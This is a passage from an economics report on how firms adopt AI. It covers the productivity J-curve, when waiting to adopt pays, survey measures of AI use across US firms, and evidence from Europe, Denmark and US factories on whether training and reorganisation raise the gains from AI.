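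Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They report that they estimated the ratios for software from data, whereas the original study had used a set of plausible values. They found that software caused official figures to understate American productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year, twice the peak in the original study. With research and organisational capital included, the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019. The effect of software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period in Germany and Britain, and there was hardly any in France and Japan.

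This could mean that American firms reorganised much more around their software, which is how Bounfour and colleagues interpret it. But American technology companies also had very high share prices in those years, and the method cannot separate the two explanations. The software data are also rough, because Bounfour and colleagues did not have each firm's software assets and estimated them by multiplying its total assets by the average software share in its industry.

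In several cases they found that a dollar of software or research was associated with less than a dollar of market value, which would imply negative intangible capital. They treated these results as anomalies and substituted the five-country average. Assuming zero intangible capital in those cases did not change their conclusions, but a method that discards values below one cannot show that firms wasted their money.

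### When waiting is worth more than adopting

The J-curve applies to firms that have already begun adopting. Other firms may have a good reason to wait, even when adopting would be profitable today.

Suppose integrating an AI system would save a firm $1 million a year for ever, starting a year after it adopts. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those savings are worth $10 million on the day of adoption. Integration costs $3 million now, but that cost falls by 30 per cent a year as tools improve.

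| When the firm adopts | Integration cost at that time ($ million) | Value of the project today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| In one year | 2.10 | 7.18 |
| In two years | 1.47 | 7.05 |
| In three years | 1.03 | 6.74 |

Waiting one year is the best choice. The firm loses $1 million in savings, but integration becomes $0.9 million cheaper and keeping the $3 million for another year is worth $0.3 million. After that, the cost has less far to fall, so waiting another year loses money. In general, the firm should add the discount rate to the rate at which the integration cost is falling, multiply the sum by that cost, and wait as long as the result is greater than the yearly saving. With these figures, it should wait whenever integration costs more than $2.5 million.

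If the cost were falling by only 10 per cent a year, the firm would do best to adopt at once. Fast progress can therefore delay a profitable adoption, and so can the expectation of fast progress, even if it proves wrong. A firm that waited for a 30 per cent fall and got 10 per cent would have a project with a present value of $6.64 million, when adopting at once would have been worth $7 million.

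Waiting gains the firm only about $180,000 here, and competition can easily eliminate that gain. If rivals use the year to win some of the firm's customers and permanently reduce its yearly saving by more than 2 per cent, the firm should adopt now. Learning by doing can also favour adopting now. Engineers who have connected one system to a firm's records will probably connect the next one faster, and if that experience is worth more than $180,000, the firm should start. Sometimes the cost falls only through the firm's own practice, because the difficulty lies in its own data and rules. Waiting a year then leaves the cost at $3 million and reduces the project's value to $6.36 million.

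The reason integration is getting cheaper therefore matters a great deal. If suppliers are improving their tools, or more capable AI is taking over some of the work, each firm benefits from waiting. If software firms and consultants are learning from their early customers, each firm would like the others to adopt first. The second case is a version of the waiting problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, except that customers are waiting for one another.

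### Replacing one task or redesigning the system

So far we have treated integration as a single project with a known saving. In practice, a firm can often choose between using AI for one task and reorganising several tasks around it. The insurer in the first section lost money by adding a model to its old process. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, suggest that this can also happen because AI makes decisions more varied, and people elsewhere in the firm may have relied on those decisions being the same every time.

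They describe a retailer in which one employee chooses what to recommend to customers and another chooses what to stock. Without AI, the first employee recommends the bestseller to everybody. Many customers would prefer something else, but the stock buyer always knows what to order. An AI that predicts each customer's taste makes the recommendations better and the buyer's job much harder.

How much this matters depends on whether the organisation is modular, meaning that one decision can still pay off when another goes wrong. Amazon is their example of a modular retailer. A customer may accept a product that is not quite the best match because it is in stock and convenient to buy. Stitch Fix, which sends customers clothes that it has chosen for them, is less modular. If the customer dislikes the clothes and returns them, it was no use having them in the warehouse. In the model, the retailer's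 return is

R = m(αA + γB) + (1 − m)βAB,

where A is 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if not, and B is 1 if the stock matches the recommendation and 0 if not. The degree of modularity, m, runs from 0 to 1. A fully modular retailer earns α for a right recommendation and γ for matching stock, separately. A retailer with no modularity earns β, which is more than α and γ together, but only when both decisions succeed.

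Suppose α is 4, γ is 2 and β is 10, and the bestseller suits half of all customers. These figures are invented and exclude the costs of the AI and the reorganisation.

| What the retailer does | Average return, fully modular | Average return, not modular |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the bestseller to everyone | 4 | 5 |
| Uses AI for recommendations only | 5 | 5 |
| Uses AI and tells the stock buyer what it predicts | 6 | 10 |

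When AI is used in only one task, the modular retailer gains a little. The non-modular retailer gains nothing, because its recommendations are perfect but the recommended products are out of stock half the time. Once the two employees share information, the non-modular retailer gains far more. A researcher who studied only single tasks would conclude that AI was useless to this retailer, although it has the most to gain from redesign. Agrawal and colleagues treat this information sharing as a kind of co-invention.

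The modular retailer's small gain isn't guaranteed either. If having stock that matches the recommendation were worth more than making the right recommendation, using AI without telling the buyer would leave the retailer worse off than before.

In the model, which is deliberately simple, the AI predicts perfectly and both employees want the same thing. Real reorganisations shift authority from some people to others. In a 2023 interview, which UX Magazine published as *Cheap prediction, expensive change* (2026), Goldfarb argued that the main barrier is often resistance inside the organisation, not the technology. He called AI in an existing workflow a "point solution" and a redesigned organisation a "system solution".

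Using AI for one self-contained task takes little reorganisation, so it should produce a modest gain fairly soon, with hardly any dip in productivity. Redesigning the system should produce a deeper dip first and, if it succeeds, a larger gain later. If most firms begin with self-contained tasks, an economy could go through a few years of small, quick gains before any J-curve starts.

### Which vision tasks were worth automating in 2023?

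Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much single-task automation would be worth its cost at the prices of the time. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of other kinds of AI. From a US government database of occupations, they picked 414 tasks in which a worker mainly looks at something, such as checking trays for missing items. People who knew the jobs told them how accurate a worker had to be. They then compared the cost of an equally accurate system with the pay it would save over five years.

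Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 per cent of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. A camera and a trained model might do this instead, but would save only about $14,000 a year. They estimate that the engineering for such a system would cost $1.765 million up front and about $243,000 a year in maintenance. Even if data and computing were free, a firm would need roughly 220 bakers for the savings in salaries to cover that cost over five years.

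Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 per cent of all pay in American businesses outside farming. Firms would have saved money by automating only the tasks that made up 23 per cent of that pay, or 0.4 per cent of all pay. Changing any one cost assumption within a reasonable range raised the 23 per cent to at most 33 per cent. This is reassuring because the engineering cost came from a single project, which forecast trends over time instead of interpreting images.

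Svanberg and colleagues also considered a "bare-bones" case in which data and computing were free and a small team could set up the system for $165,000 and maintain it for about $123,000 a year. Even then, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 49 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, because much of the work is spread thinly across small firms. The bakery would still need about 55 bakers for the system to pay for itself. Each further increase in the share worth automating required costs to fall by a multiple, not by a fixed amount.

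These historical figures are based on the assumption that a firm trains a system for each task, but a firm can now often show its photographs to a general model that already recognises spoiled food. Costs today are closer to the bare-bones case, and for some tasks they are probably lower still. The point about scale is less dated, because somebody must still connect the camera, test the results and deal with mistakes. A supplier that sells the same system to thousands of bakeries can spread much of that cost, but finding and serving so many small customers is also expensive.

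Some of the same researchers later considered firms that could automate part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) found that about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each firm paid for its own system, mostly through partial automation. Moving from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy, so a firm often saves most by stopping short of near-perfection. The share worth automating rose sharply when all firms with the same task used one system. Li and colleagues measured costs and complexity differently, so their lower figure does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

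Estimates like these can overstate or understate adoption. Svanberg and colleagues asked whether automation would be profitable now, not whether it would be more profitable next year, so some firms with a profitable project might still wait. They also assumed that tasks stay the same and explicitly left out deeper changes in production. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, these estimates measure the value of AI in one task, which can be zero even for a firm that would gain a lot from a redesign.

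### What would count against a J-curve?

The J-curve predicts weak productivity after heavy spending on a technology, but weak productivity has many other possible causes. The technology may not be very useful, as the economist Robert Gordon argued about recent digital inventions. Firms may have bought it and barely used it, or they may be waiting for integration to get cheaper, in which case they are not building hidden capital. They may have reorganised badly.

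Even a dip followed by a recovery is weak evidence that the project succeeded. Suppose the intangible capital of the firm in the first table had returned nothing. Its counted output would have run 95, 95, 95, 100. That looks like a J-curve too, because output recovers as soon as the staff go back to their ordinary work. The successful firm, however, ends up at 103, above where it would have been without the project. To see this difference, an economist needs a good estimate of what output would have been without the project, usually from similar firms that did not reorganise.

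So to support the case for a J-curve, researchers need separate evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation, such as hours of training, engineers' time or consultants' bills, and that this investment is growing faster than the capital stock. They also need evidence of higher output later in the firms that invested most, which is the kind of evidence Bijnens, Konings and Putseys look for in the records of Belgian firms. Share prices are a poor substitute because they include investors' forecasts of the returns in question.

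The clearest evidence against a J-curve would be firms that finished reorganising several years ago but still produce no more from the same recorded inputs than similar firms that never started. Poor productivity among firms that spent very little on reorganisation would also count against it, because hidden investment couldn't explain the shortfall. Large gains straight after adoption, with no dip, would suggest that the technology needed few complements. Anyone who predicts a J-curve should also say in advance roughly how long the low part will last, because the model sets no limit and any disappointing year could otherwise be explained as further investment.

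It is not yet clear from the American figures whether the later rise has begun. For software and organisational capital, Bounfour and colleagues found that official statistics were still understating productivity growth at the end of the 2010s, so their data show only the dip. They note that American productivity has since grown faster, by 2.1 per cent a year in the business cycle that began in late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous cycle, and regard this as consistent with their results. But in the model, official statistics overstate productivity growth only once hidden investment is growing more slowly than the capital stock. If firms are now rapidly increasing their spending on reorganising around AI, the statistics still understate growth, and the recent improvement must have another cause.

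## How widely and how deeply do firms use AI today?

About a quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the past fortnight. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new term would affect the answers, but the share had hardly changed by the start of November, when it was 25.0 per cent.

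Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data cover only businesses in the records of Ramp, a business payments company. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, described in Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

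### Why the estimates differ

The best period for comparing measures is the winter of 2025–26, when several surveys ran at about the same time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also recalculates the Bureau's figure with more weight on larger firms.

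| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, each counting once | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
| Workers | Using generative AI for their own job | 41% |
| Executives, weighted by employment | Firm uses language models to generate text | 54% |
| The same executives | Firm uses any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |

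When firms are weighted by employment, a firm with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. The 32 per cent is therefore the share of employees whose firms use AI, whether or not they use it themselves. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but have 27 per cent of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1 per cent and have 56 per cent. In Willison's chart of the Census data, 41 per cent of these large firms used AI by October 2026, compared with 23 per cent of firms with one to four employees. Applying the October rates to Allen's size groups gives about 23 per cent of firms, or about 34 per cent when weighted by employment.

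Allen thinks these differences are probably the main reason the estimates disagree. But they can't fully explain the executives' answers, because weighting the Census responses by employment raises the figure only from 18 to 32 per cent, still far below 54 or 78.

Differences between the surveys' questions probably explain much of the rest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for processing data. A list reminds people of things they might otherwise forget. The Census Bureau asks a single question about a two-week period. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", because it wanted to capture substantial use. Allen suggests that its respondents may still leave out minor uses. About a tenth of them answer that they do not know. Executives may be better informed, but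 they may also feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

The workers' answers suggest that the Census Bureau misses some AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms whose workers use AI for any work task employ 41 per cent of all employees. But in the workers' survey, 41 per cent said that they personally used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if everyone used AI at every firm where anyone did. That is very unlikely, and the British government's *AI Adoption Research* puts the average at 30 per cent of staff in businesses that use AI. The workers' survey is online and also reaches people outside private firms, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, some of the managers who fill in the Census form probably don't know about all of their staff's AI use.

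The Census figure is still the best available estimate of the share of businesses that have adopted AI. The workers' survey gives a better idea of how many people use AI at work, and Allen treats the executives' figures as an upper limit on how many have access to it.

### How much do adopters use it?

All of these measures count even occasional users. In November 2025, only 12 per cent of workers used generative AI every day, according to Allen. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

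In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They found users across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used generative AI. People doing very similar work can buy the same models, so the models' capabilities cannot be the only limit on use.

The Census Bureau asked more detailed questions between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10 per cent of those it approached. Random error is small in a sample of that size, but the results would still be biased if the firms that ignored the survey use AI more, or less, than those that replied.

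Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adopters used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list. The most common were sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and information technology (41 per cent), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. In Allen's figures, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled when the Bureau broadened its question from producing goods or services to any business function, so many manufacturers seem to use AI in the office and not on the factory floor.

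Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 per cent used it for writing or editing and half for finding information or technical help. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that only 13 per cent used it for coding.

### Assistance, replacement and reorganisation

Bonney and colleagues report that 66 per cent of firms used AI only to augment tasks, that is, to help employees with work they already did. But in national results from the same survey, given in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 51.5 per cent of AI-using firms said that AI had not performed, supplemented or introduced any task. The 66 per cent must therefore be a share of the remaining 48.5 per cent, or about 32 per cent of all adopters. Tabarrok's figures for all adopters fit this reading: 44 per cent said that AI supplemented an employee's task, 11 per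 cent that it introduced a new one, and 10 per cent that it performed a task an employee used to do.

Half of adopters reported no effect on any task, which is odd because writing and editing are such common uses. Perhaps many respondents thought help with an email was too minor to mention. By either way of counting, assistance is much more common than replacement. AI replaced existing software or equipment at 16 per cent of adopters, more than the share where it took over employees' tasks.

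Very few firms thought AI had changed the size of their workforce. In Tabarrok's summary, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced employment in the previous six months and 2.3 per cent said it had increased employment. The answers were similar two years earlier. But among firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent.

Managers may not notice every effect on employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly payroll records to follow Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms, relative to its earlier path, was 11 per cent lower than at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled might well answer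 in a survey that AI had not affected employment. The Danish firms were early adopters in a different country, so the 11 per cent figure does not apply to the United States, but the finding is a good reason to treat survey answers of "no change" with some caution.

In its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the U.S. Census Bureau also asked firms what they had changed in order to use AI. Tabarrok reports that 64 per cent of adopters had changed nothing. Fifteen per cent had trained existing staff, 15 per cent had developed new workflows, and just over 1 per cent had hired people with AI skills. The listed answers also included buying computing power, equipment, software and cloud services. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that 7 per cent of adopters in that state had bought new equipment, and that the state's other answers were close to the national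 ones.

Most adopters therefore resemble the insurer that added a model to its old claims process. If 18 per cent of firms used AI and 15 per cent of those developed new workflows, only about 3 per cent of all American firms did both. However, the Bureau asked only about the previous six months, so a firm that trained its whole staff in early 2025 could truthfully report no changes. It also did not ask how much firms had spent. A few very large companies could be building a lot of intangible capital, but most adopters showed little sign that winter of the heavy, uncounted investment that would produce a J-curve.

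### Inside the firms that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise

Usage records don't depend on what managers know or remember. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that an employer manages centrally. OpenAI, which sells the product, produced the study from its own customers' data. Three of the researchers work at OpenAI, and the company paid the other two, both academics, as contractors.

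The records cover organisations that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026. Chatterji and colleagues analysed 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations to see which workers used ChatGPT Enterprise. They sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 of these organisations by task. They also compared 417 listed American companies that used the product with 11,784 that did not appear to, though some of these may use a competitor's product.

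ChatGPT's output for these customers, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, output grew roughly fourfold, so existing and new customers each accounted for about half of the total growth.

Growth sped up in early 2026 for old and new customers alike. A better model or new features would fit this timing more closely than each organisation gradually learning to use the product, which should have sped up growth earlier for those that joined earlier. Chatterji and colleagues conclude only that something affected customers broadly. Tokens are an imperfect measure of useful work, because a model that gives longer answers produces more of them.

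The listed companies that adopted the product were much larger than those that didn't. In 2024 the median adopter had 2,934 employees and spent $113 million on research and development, compared with 424 employees and $10 million at the median non-adopter. Among adopters, however, larger companies used the product less per employee.

Adopters had also invested more in intangible assets before ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues estimated each company's accumulated spending per employee as of 2021 in three areas: research, software, and selling and administration, which includes much of the cost of management and training. Companies that had spent more in any of these areas were more likely to adopt. The link was strongest for selling and administration, but that link halved and lost statistical significance when they excluded technology companies and other research-heavy industries.

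One would expect this if AI is easier to use in firms that already have good management, software and training. But selling and administrative spending also pays for many office workers, who have the most use for a chatbot. A company could score highly on this measure because it has a lot of documents to write, without being any better at reorganising.

More than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text with ChatGPT, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. This looks more like many people getting help with their own tasks than firms redesigning their processes. But the study excludes models that firms connect directly to their own software, where a redesigned claims process, for example, would probably appear. Its data also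 end in March 2026, when software agents that carry out longer jobs still produced little of the output.

### Why do large and knowledge-intensive firms lead?

Smith reports that in the winter survey, 38 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, as did 34 per cent in professional services and 30 per cent in finance. Use was lower in manufacturing (12 per cent) and construction (9 per cent). Among very large firms in the three leading sectors, 50 to 60 per cent used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

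Large firms can afford integration more easily, but they are also more likely to report using AI simply because they have more employees. If every employee at every firm had a 1 per cent chance of using AI in a given fortnight, a firm with five employees would have about a 5 per cent chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 250 would have about a 92 per cent chance. The actual gap between small and large firms is far narrower, so respondents evidently do not report every individual user, but headcount probably explains some of the gap.

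The reasons that other firms give for not using AI are also hard to interpret. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI, 63 per cent said that it did not apply to their business, while only 7 per cent called it too expensive and 6 per cent mentioned a lack of skilled staff. These answers may understate how many firms are held back by the cost of integration, because firms rarely work out the price of a redesign that they have never considered. For example, a baker who would need a $165,000 project to check ingredients for spoilage might say that AI does not apply to the business.

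Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions and tasks, and invested more in it, tended to report better commercial performance. Broad use might improve performance, or firms that are doing well might have more money and time to experiment. They also found that job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more functions or had made more operational changes for it. Once they accounted for these two factors, using AI for more worker tasks had no significant link to cuts. This fits the idea that reorganisation changes staffing more than using AI to assist individual workers does, but a firm that had already decided to cut jobs might have adopted AI as part of the same plan.

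## Do firms that invest in complements gain more from AI?

AI can help people with particular tasks. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. New and less skilled agents improved by 35 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved. But studies like this measure what a tool adds to an existing job, not whether an employer gains more from AI by also spending on training, data or new processes.

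Ideally, a researcher would assign AI and training to firms at random, so that some had both, some only one and some neither, like the four rows of the insurer's table in the first section. In practice, firms choose for themselves, which can make AI and training look complementary when they are not.

Suppose one firm in five is well run. Well-run firms produce 110 per worker, other firms produce 100, and neither AI nor training affects output. A well-run firm has a 60 per cent chance of adopting AI and, separately, a 60 per cent chance of training its staff heavily. For other firms, each chance is 20 per cent. Average output per worker would then be as follows.

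| | Little training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100.6 | 102.7 |
| AI | 102.7 | 106.9 |

In a hypothetical example where AI adds nothing in any firm, it still appears to add 2.1 in firms that train little and 4.2 in firms that train heavily. These apparent gains come from good management, because 69 per cent of the firms with both AI and heavy training are well run, compared with 27 per cent of the firms with only one and 6 per cent of the firms with neither. This bias is a realistic concern, since the ChatGPT Enterprise buyers that Chatterji and colleagues studied had already invested more in intangible assets.

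### The average gain in Europe

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, made a serious attempt to get around this problem. They matched firms' accounts with responses to a yearly European Investment Bank survey, which covers about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States.

Their method needs an instrument, something that affects whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection with its productivity. They matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, innovation, management practices and sources of finance. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI in place of the European firm's own decision. If most of a Spanish parts maker's American counterparts use AI, the technology probably suits that kind of business, regardless of what the Spanish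 managers think of it.

On this basis, AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average. Employment did not fall in the short run, and wages were higher. Medium and large firms gained the most. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, an increase in the amount of capital per worker.

The main threat to this result is the matching. A well-managed European firm is matched with well-managed American firms, which may use AI more because they are well managed. The American adoption rate would then reflect the European firm's management quality as well as its exposure to AI. Aldasoro and colleagues control for country, sector, year and financial differences, but these controls may not fully solve the problem. They also had only about one American firm for every fifteen European ones, so many European firms must share the same counterparts.

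The survey covers "big data analytics and AI" together, and the data run from 2019 to 2024. Castellacci notes that the data do not distinguish between types of AI, or between firms that built their own systems and firms that bought them. Much of the 4 per cent may therefore come from older kinds of data analysis, so that figure is not a good estimate of what a language model adds.

In *Europe’s position in the global AI landscape*, three of the same researchers (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026) used the survey to compare each firm with itself before and after it adopted big data analytics or AI. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as consistently good management. They still found higher total factor productivity after adoption, especially in high-tech manufacturing. They estimate that average growth in total factor productivity between 2019 and 2025 was 0.34 percentage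 points higher than it would have been without adoption, and that adoption accounted for about 12 per cent of the total gain.

This comparison could still be misleading if firms hired better managers in the same year they bought AI. Revoltella and colleagues also measured output by turnover, so a firm that raised its prices would look more productive. AI users may have raised prices more than other firms did. In a survey by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, heavy users of AI expected their selling prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), the same ECB study found no statistically significant difference in productivity overall.

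The two analyses of the European Investment Bank's survey also differ on where the gain comes from. If adopters produce more because they have more capital per worker, their total factor productivity, which already accounts for capital, should hardly rise. Both find a gain from adoption, but its source is much less certain.

### Does training add to the gain?

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro and colleagues also conclude that firms gain more from AI if they invest in software and data or in training. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that an extra percentage point of spending on training amplified the effect of AI by 5.9 per cent, and an extra point on software and data infrastructure amplified it by 2.4 per cent.

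This wording can be read in two ways, with very different results. If one more point of spending on training multiplies the original gain by 1.059, a 4 per cent gain becomes 4.2 per cent. If it adds 5.9 percentage points, the gain becomes 9.9 per cent, and the extra training contributes more than the AI itself. For software and data, the gain would become either 4.1 or 6.4 per cent. Aldasoro and colleagues call the role of these investments "critical", which fits the larger figures better. But those figures are surprisingly high for such a small change in spending, and five more points of training would not necessarily have five times the effect.

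On either reading, the evidence for training is weaker than the evidence for AI. The American adoption rates help to separate the effect of AI from the effect of a firm's own choices, but they don't do the same for the effect of training. A growing firm may train more people because it has hired more. So even if AI caused the 4 per cent gain, training may not have caused the extra gain at firms that spent more on it.

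Danish data show more clearly what employers did. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development.

At workplaces that did not encourage chatbots or provide tools or training, about 40 per cent of workers had used one for work and roughly 7 per cent used one daily. Where the employer did all three, 93 per cent had used one, 28 per cent used one daily and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Workers were also about twice as likely to take on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output, writing rules for its use and fitting it into existing work, if their employer was active in these ways.

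Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects of more than 2 per cent. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, and compared workplaces in the same way. The result held even where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided tools and training.

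The savings may have been smaller than workers thought. Or they may have been real, but employers had not yet turned them into higher pay or fewer hours, since 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. The study's data can't show which explanation is right, because its financial records for firms stopped in 2022 and it had no direct measure of productivity. The payroll study by Bonin and colleagues, which followed Danish firms for almost a year longer, found lower employment at small adopters, so some effects may have come later.

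Chatbot use may also lead employers to encourage it, since an employer has more reason to pay for training if its staff already find chatbots useful. Still, the difference in daily use, 7 per cent against 28 per cent, is large, and permission, tools and training probably caused part of it. The Danish evidence is therefore fairly good on whether complements increase the use of AI, but it does not show whether the extra use made firms more productive.

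### Is there a dip first?

The best evidence on the timing of gains comes from American factories and mostly concerns AI from before ChatGPT. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau on surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and linked them to performance records for tens of thousands of businesses up to 2022. Industrial AI includes software that finds defects in photographs of finished products.

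McElheran and colleagues scored each plant on its use of AI. After accounting for plants' other digital technology, which many studies leave out, they found that plants scoring one standard deviation higher had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity. This is striking because one would expect firms to choose AI where it was likely to help.

McElheran and colleagues also used an instrument, based on whether a lack of AI skills had prevented a plant from adopting AI, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44 per cent. They stress that this figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on skills, not to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted anyway. A loss that large would threaten many factories with closure, so it is safer to treat the estimate as further evidence that the early effect was negative than as a measurement of its size.

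In the J-curve model, only the statistics get worse, but these factories had real difficulties. They built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought industrial robots and cut jobs, so counting intangible capital better would not have removed the whole dip.

Early adopters later grew faster on average, particularly young ones. Among younger plants, an AI-use score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference was associated with 0.8 per cent growth in employment over four years, while sector employment fell by 1.5 per cent.

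This does not show that the same factories lost productivity and then recovered. McElheran and colleagues do not know when each plant adopted AI, so they cannot say when a typical plant recovered. The later comparison also includes only plants that survived, which makes the average outcome look better. The early loss was in total factor productivity, but the later gain for young plants was in labour productivity, which extra robots could have raised without making the plants more efficient overall.

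Older plants suffered most of the losses. Giving up structured management practices that had worked well can explain about half of the fall in their total factor productivity. Many of these were "lean" practices, in which a factory keeps very little stock, responds to actual orders and lets workers deal with problems as they arise. Forecasting software, by contrast, is more useful to a factory that makes goods in advance and stores them. Managers may have dropped the old practices to make room for AI, or lost control of them during the upheaval.

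This is some of the strongest evidence that complements affect the returns to AI, because it follows changes in management instead of only comparing good firms with bad ones. However, a plant in trouble for some other reason might have neglected its management and lost productivity at the same time. The finding also complicates the usual advice to invest in good management before adopting AI, since a practice that works very well without AI may not suit it.

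Some of the gains also appeared elsewhere in the company. McElheran and colleagues, using a similar statistical method, estimated that plants without AI had 40 per cent higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used it at other plants. This estimate is also large enough to treat with caution. But if even part of it is real, comparisons of single plants will miss some of the benefit, just as a study of only the retailer's recommendations would miss the value of telling the stock buyer.

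In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 510 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 2016 and 2025. They extracted the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual report to the financial regulator, and a language model scored them from 1, for no sign of adoption, to 5, for AI embedded across the business. In 2025, 11 per cent of companies scored 5 and a further 10 per cent scored 4.

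Profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption. The curve plots margins against depth of adoption, not time, so it does not show that companies with poor margins recovered later. It is closer to the insurer's table, where the model lost money without a new process. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and either revenue per employee or capital spending, and they make no claim about causes.

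The higher margins may not be a return on integration, for two reasons. To score 5, a company had to describe AI as a core part of its strategy and financial performance, which it is more likely to do if AI has already been profitable. The score therefore partly measures the result it is supposed to explain. Also, two-thirds of the companies scoring 4 or 5 were in the technology sector, and some of them earn money by selling AI or the equipment for it. Their profits are weak evidence of what an insurer would gain by using AI.

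*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) cautions that poor early results do not mean that gains are on the way. The older factories may have been making changes that would improve their results later, or they may just have become less well run.

### Why executives report larger gains than revenue shows

If managers can see improvements before they reach the accounts, their reports might help to show whether the gains from AI are delayed or smaller than expected. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked directly about changes due to AI, so they did not have to compare adopters with other firms.

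On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated the productivity gain from those answers. This gain was only about 0.8 per cent in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

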